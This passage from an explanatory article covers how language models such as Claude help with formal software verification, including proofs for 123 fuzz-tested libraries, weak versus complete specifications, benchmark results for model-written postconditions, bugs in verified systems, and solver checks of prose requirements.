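Success stories are also more likely to appear in print. Suppose 100 teams try the method and 20 succeed. If half of the successful teams publish a report and one in 20 of the others does, readers will see ten successes and four failures, and a method that works 20% of the time will seem to work 71% of the time. The actual numbers are unknown, but authors who sell the tool have a clear incentive to publish successes. Abdo and Brom reduced this problem by including all nine features they had run with the final version of their workflow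 over about seven weeks, including four that were unfinished.

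## How much specification checking machines can take over

Formal verification could let people know something definite about code without reading it. As in Djinnlang, they would read formal specifications of at least the most important requirements, and conventional software would check an AI model's proof that the code meets those specifications. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI can automate the proofs, developers can prove that security flaws are absent instead of racing to patch each new one. Galois sells verification work, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

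Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, credits AI coding with reviving interest in verification, because agents make the work faster and developers who understand less of their own code need some other assurance that it works.

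### Proofs for 123 libraries

In the project that Anthropic describes, a collaboration with the start-up Theorem, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The properties came from fuzz tests, which feed a library random inputs to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source software. A simplified one for an image library might look like this:

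```
def fuzz_test(data):
    picture = decode(data)
    assert picture.width >= 0
```

A fuzzer can try billions of inputs, but there are about 10²⁴ possible ten-byte inputs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted the existing tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved those specifications for every input up to 64 MB. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the proven property as a normal exit, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude also prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

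The proofs come to about 180 million lines, or roughly 33 lines per machine instruction for a typical program. In the late 1970s, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis objected that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read and discuss its proof, and that nobody would do this for the long, tedious proofs that programs need. A proof checker called Rocq checks Claude's proofs, so nobody has to read them. But the objection still applies to the specifications, which people do have to read.

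The developers who wrote the fuzz tests for the 123 libraries had already chosen which functions to call and which assertions to make, and Anthropic and Theorem chose the general property that nothing should crash, so nobody had to decide separately what each library should do. Someone who wants to rely on the proofs can check the conversion method once and then read the short test for the library they use.

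The property also leaves out most of what a user wants. If `decode` ignored its input and always returned a blank picture, it would pass the test above for every input, and a prover could confirm that. The proofs don't cover larger inputs, functions that no test calls, or programs that run several threads at once. The proofs are also for code compiled for RISC-V processors, while most servers and many PCs use x86, which is harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a Linux process running a complete x86 program, so the x86 gap is probably temporary.

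Some proofs show much more than the absence of crashes. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows RFC 1950, the published standard for its compressed data format. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system that turned the prose of network standards into formal descriptions and generated verified parsers for 20 formats. In both cases, a standard already defined the right behaviour.

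In *lf-lean*, the company Theorem tried to make one human decision cover many tasks by having people define a generator that produces a specification for each task. The tasks were translations from Rocq into Lean, both languages for writing and checking proofs. Theorem reports a 350-fold speedup over manual verification, with the same amount of human oversight however many translations there are. This works because a faithful translation means the same thing every time, whereas no generator can work out how many days a particular shop should allow for refunds.

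Proof is becoming less of an obstacle. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* found that, through April 2026, the gap between how often two families of leading models passed tests and how often they completed proofs was at least 75 percentage points on 20 programming tasks. By October, Claude was proving properties of compiled libraries. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, are probably right that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing what to assume.

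### How a proof succeeds against a weak specification

GPT-4's specification for the elements two lists share, which expert reviewers rated "strong", shows how little a successful proof can mean. Lahiri gives it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In simpler notation, its two conditions are:

```
for every value v:
    v in result → (v in list1 and v in list2)
for any two different positions i and j:
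    result[i] ≠ result[j]
```

The arrow → means "implies". If a program always returns an empty list, Dafny has to prove that every element of the result is in both input lists. The result has no elements that could make this false, so the proof succeeds.

The correction replaces the arrow with ↔, which means "if and only if":

```
for every value v:
    v in result ↔ (v in list1 and v in list2)
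```

A value that is in both lists must now be in the result, so an empty list fails whenever the lists share anything.

Software can find this kind of weakness before anyone has written the program. It needs some inputs with outputs known to be right. A sound specification accepts all of them. The software then alters the outputs and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects:

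completeness score = altered outputs rejected / all altered outputs

For example, the lists [1,2,3,5] and [2,3,5,6] share [2,3,5]. Four alterations give these results:

| Altered output | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| [] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2,3] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2,3,5,6] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2,2,3,5] | Rejects | Rejects |
| Score | 50% | 100% |

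The score depends on the choice of alterations. If the user wants the result sorted, [5,3,2] is a fifth wrong output. The corrected specification accepts it, so the specification's score falls to 80%. If order doesn't matter, [5,3,2] is also correct and shouldn't count. Someone has to decide whether order matters before software can classify this output.

Even so, such scores can reveal errors that experts miss. Lahiri reports that, in the evaluation that exposed the shared-elements specification, the scores revealed three specifications that people had labelled wrongly and two with copy-and-paste errors.

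### What tests of specifications have found

Two studies from 2026 reached very different results on how well models write specifications. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could add specifications and proof hints to 110 short Dafny programs, given the code, a description in ordinary language, and tests. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, working in parallel, succeeded on about half the programs at the first attempt. With the verifier's error messages and up to eight attempts, they succeeded on 98.2%.

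The tests in this study checked the specifications as well as the code. When Dafny verifies a test, it ignores the function's body and uses only its specification. One function searches a list for a value and returns its position, or −1 if the value is absent. Claude once wrote a postcondition for it that allowed −1 and all the valid positions but didn't exclude other negative numbers. The code never returns those numbers, and it passed verification. But one test required a search for 2 in [3,2,1,3] to return 1. From the specification alone, Dafny could prove only that the result was 1 or some number below −1, so the test failed and exposed the gap in the specification.

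Faria and colleagues examined 165 of Claude's failed attempts by hand. In seven, the code passed verification, and the workflow would have accepted it if the tests had not revealed a weak or missing postcondition.

The final specifications were equivalent to an expert's for 106 of the 110 programs. Ordinary tests missed the faults in the other four. Three allowed inputs that the description excluded, and one was too strict. For the search function, a specification is too strict if it requires the position of the first match when any match would do. To catch this, the researchers added tests that should fail. Since 3 appears twice in [3,2,1,3], Dafny shouldn't be able to prove that a search for it returns 0. If it can, the specification is too strict. With this feedback, Claude corrected all four.

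In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) used 420 harder tasks from 121 open-source Python and Java projects. They altered each function to create about 24 faulty versions on average. A set of postconditions counted as correct if the original function never violated it during the project's tests, and as complete if it also rejected every faulty version.

| Model | Correct, one attempt | Complete, one attempt | Correct, at least one of five | Complete, at least one of five |
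|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 26% | 80% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63% | 21% | 82% | 29% |

Claude wrote correct postconditions more often than GPT-5 but complete ones less often, so a team that checked only for correctness would have picked the model that missed more bugs. The researchers examined 50 cases in which correct postconditions had failed to catch a faulty version of the function. In 78% of them, the postconditions constrained the return value too loosely, for example by checking only its type or a rough range. Given only the code, Claude wrote complete postconditions for 39% of functions under 20 lines but only 8% of those with 40 lines or more.

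The standard for completeness was strict, since a set that rejected 23 of 24 faulty versions still failed. Newer models would probably do better. The models in this study got no feedback, whereas those in the Dafny study could revise their work after each failure. The difference in results suggests that models write much better specifications when a tool shows them what is wrong, but the Dafny programs were also much simpler, averaging 23 lines of code.

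All these methods depend on good examples. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) asked 24 models to write specifications for 40 tasks from descriptions alone. The researchers' handwritten tests ran every branch of the reference programs, which many teams would consider thorough. Of the Claude 3.7 postconditions that passed those tests, 9.6% turned out to be wrong when the researchers added automatically generated tests. The models are old, but the result mainly shows how much a handwritten test suite can miss.

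In one task, a program had to return the string with the longest "stutter", defined as a run of the same letter. No model wrote a correct postcondition. The closest attempts, by Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0, also counted repeated digits such as "11". Prasetya and colleagues concede that a human programmer might also miss the distinction between letters and digits, and someone who missed it would be unlikely to test for it.

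Extra tests were easy to generate in this study because the researchers already had a correct program and a correct specification for every task, which a team building something new does not have. If the agent writes both the specification and the examples, they can share the same misreading, and the specification will get a perfect score anyway. At least some of the examples have to come from a person, a published standard or software that already works.

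### Bugs in verified systems

Even a good specification covers only part of a running system. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems that run across several computers and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Most arose where verified code met unverified code that didn't behave as the proofs assumed. For instance, a proof might assume that the network never delivers a message twice. The study found no errors in the verified protocols themselves, which is good evidence that the proofs worked. The researchers also built a testing tool that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

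Claude's proofs about compiled code remove one such assumption, that the compiler is correct, but others remain. An Ethereum Foundation audit examined what the developers of SP1 had assumed and what they had proved. SP1 is a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The developers had disclosed that they relied on their own translation of the official RISC-V specification. They also assumed that memory stays consistent and that the mechanism joining separately proved components works. The audit then reviewed the axioms in the code, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. If axioms contradict each other, anything follows from them, including that a faulty program is correct.

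A proof may also concern a simplified copy of the program. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification firm, describe how the head of Claude Code had Claude Opus 5.5 restate an Anthropic software library in Lean. The exercise led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs, but the proofs are about the Lean version. If that version leaves out a timeout in the real code, a proof can succeed even though the timeout causes a failure.

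The proof checker is probably the least worrying part because it is small and many people depend on it. Lean (2026) also has several independently written checkers, so when two disagree about a proof, developers know that one has a bug.

These gaps explain why Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about verification but not reassured by the label "formally verified". The label can mean anything from a proof about one function in a simplified model to a proof about a whole compiled program. A reviewer needs to know which property someone proved, about which code, and under which assumptions. That is much less to read than the code, but most of it is technical, and a product owner would need help with it.

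### Checking prose for contradictions and ambiguity

A prover can't use a prose specification until someone translates it. Consider two requirements in Kiro's format:

- WHEN a customer closes an account THE SYSTEM SHALL delete the customer's records.
- WHEN a customer places an order THE SYSTEM SHALL keep the order record for seven years.

Let c mean that the customer has closed the account, o that the customer has ordered in the past seven years, and k that the system keeps the order record. The requirements become:

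c → not k, and o → k

A solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy such formulas, will find that both can be true together, as with a customer who never ordered. To find the contradiction, it has to search for a possible situation in which no choice of k works. It would then return a customer who ordered last month and closed the account today. The shop owner can see the problem at once from that example.

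The solver's logic is reliable, but the translation of the requirements into formulas may not be. Whoever wrote the formulas decided that "the customer's records" include orders. If the phrase covers only the customer's profile, there is no contradiction. A tool could translate the requirements several times and look for a situation where the translations give different results. Sharma's example of "Remove the record" would produce one, since a deleted record can't be restored but a hidden one can. Kiro's Quick Spec mode takes the simpler approach of asking the developer clarifying questions before it drafts anything, which helps only with ambiguities the agent notices.

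The evidence that language models find real errors in prose requirements is weak. In an experiment by Broccia and colleagues, ChatGPT's help didn't improve students' inspections. *Two Truths and A Lie?* found that models were better at avoiding false alarms than at finding problems. Abdo and Brom's reviewing agent reported defects, but nobody checked how many were real.

Models seem to do better when they have to produce something a machine can check. According to Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, formal verification of critical parts of the Monad blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) quotes the firm as finding that models often missed bugs in ordinary review but found them when asked to construct proofs. A proof that omits a case fails, so an awkward case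 can't go unnoticed as it can in a review. This evidence comes from one firm's experience with its own software, and it concerns code rather than specifications.

Less demanding methods work on the same principle. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes having a model write down its assumptions, then running the program on many inputs to find one that breaks them. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, presents an agent that infers properties that should always hold for a piece of code and tests them in the same way. The agent found bugs in widely used packages such as NumPy and Pandas. People still had to validate the findings extensively before reporting them, because the developers may never have intended an inferred property to hold.

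For specifications, this suggests asking a second model to describe a concrete situation in which the document gives a bad or contradictory result, instead of asking it whether the document looks right. The reviewer would then have a specific case to judge. In the TiCoder experiment, people were much better at judging cases than at judging programs without help.

### What people still have to supply

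Judging cases can be quick. If a request has 20 plausible readings and each yes-or-no question rules out half of the remaining ones, five questions are enough to settle on one. Real questions won't divide the readings so evenly, but even answering ten questions would take less time than reading a long specification. The method fails if the right reading isn't among the 20. If every version of a clinic's website displays "Email already registered", no question about how the versions differ will reveal that the message leaks private information.

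Someone has to think of privacy first. The rule itself is easy to state formally. Let r(e, A) be the message the site shows when a visitor enters the address e and A is the set of registered addresses. The message must not depend on whether e is registered:

r(e, A with e) = r(e, A without e)

Kiro's sample requirement sets the left side to "Email already registered". A solver would find no contradiction yet, because a site that showed this message to every visitor, including new ones, would satisfy both rules. If the specification also requires the site to welcome new users, the three rules can't all hold, and the solver will report the conflict.

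An organisation could write a privacy rule like this once and apply it to every login page it builds, much as Anthropic and Theorem applied one no-crash property to 123 libraries. Similarly, Lahiri points out that one well-chosen class invariant, a condition that must always hold for a whole module, can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions. Reviewers then have far less to read. A few general rules are also easier to discuss with a lawyer or a product owner than a long list of acceptance criteria.

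When the solver reports a conflict, someone still has to decide which rule to give up. A game's owner might drop the privacy rule, because the message helps players who have forgotten that they signed up. A clinic should drop the message and email the explanation instead, so that only the owner of the email address can read it.
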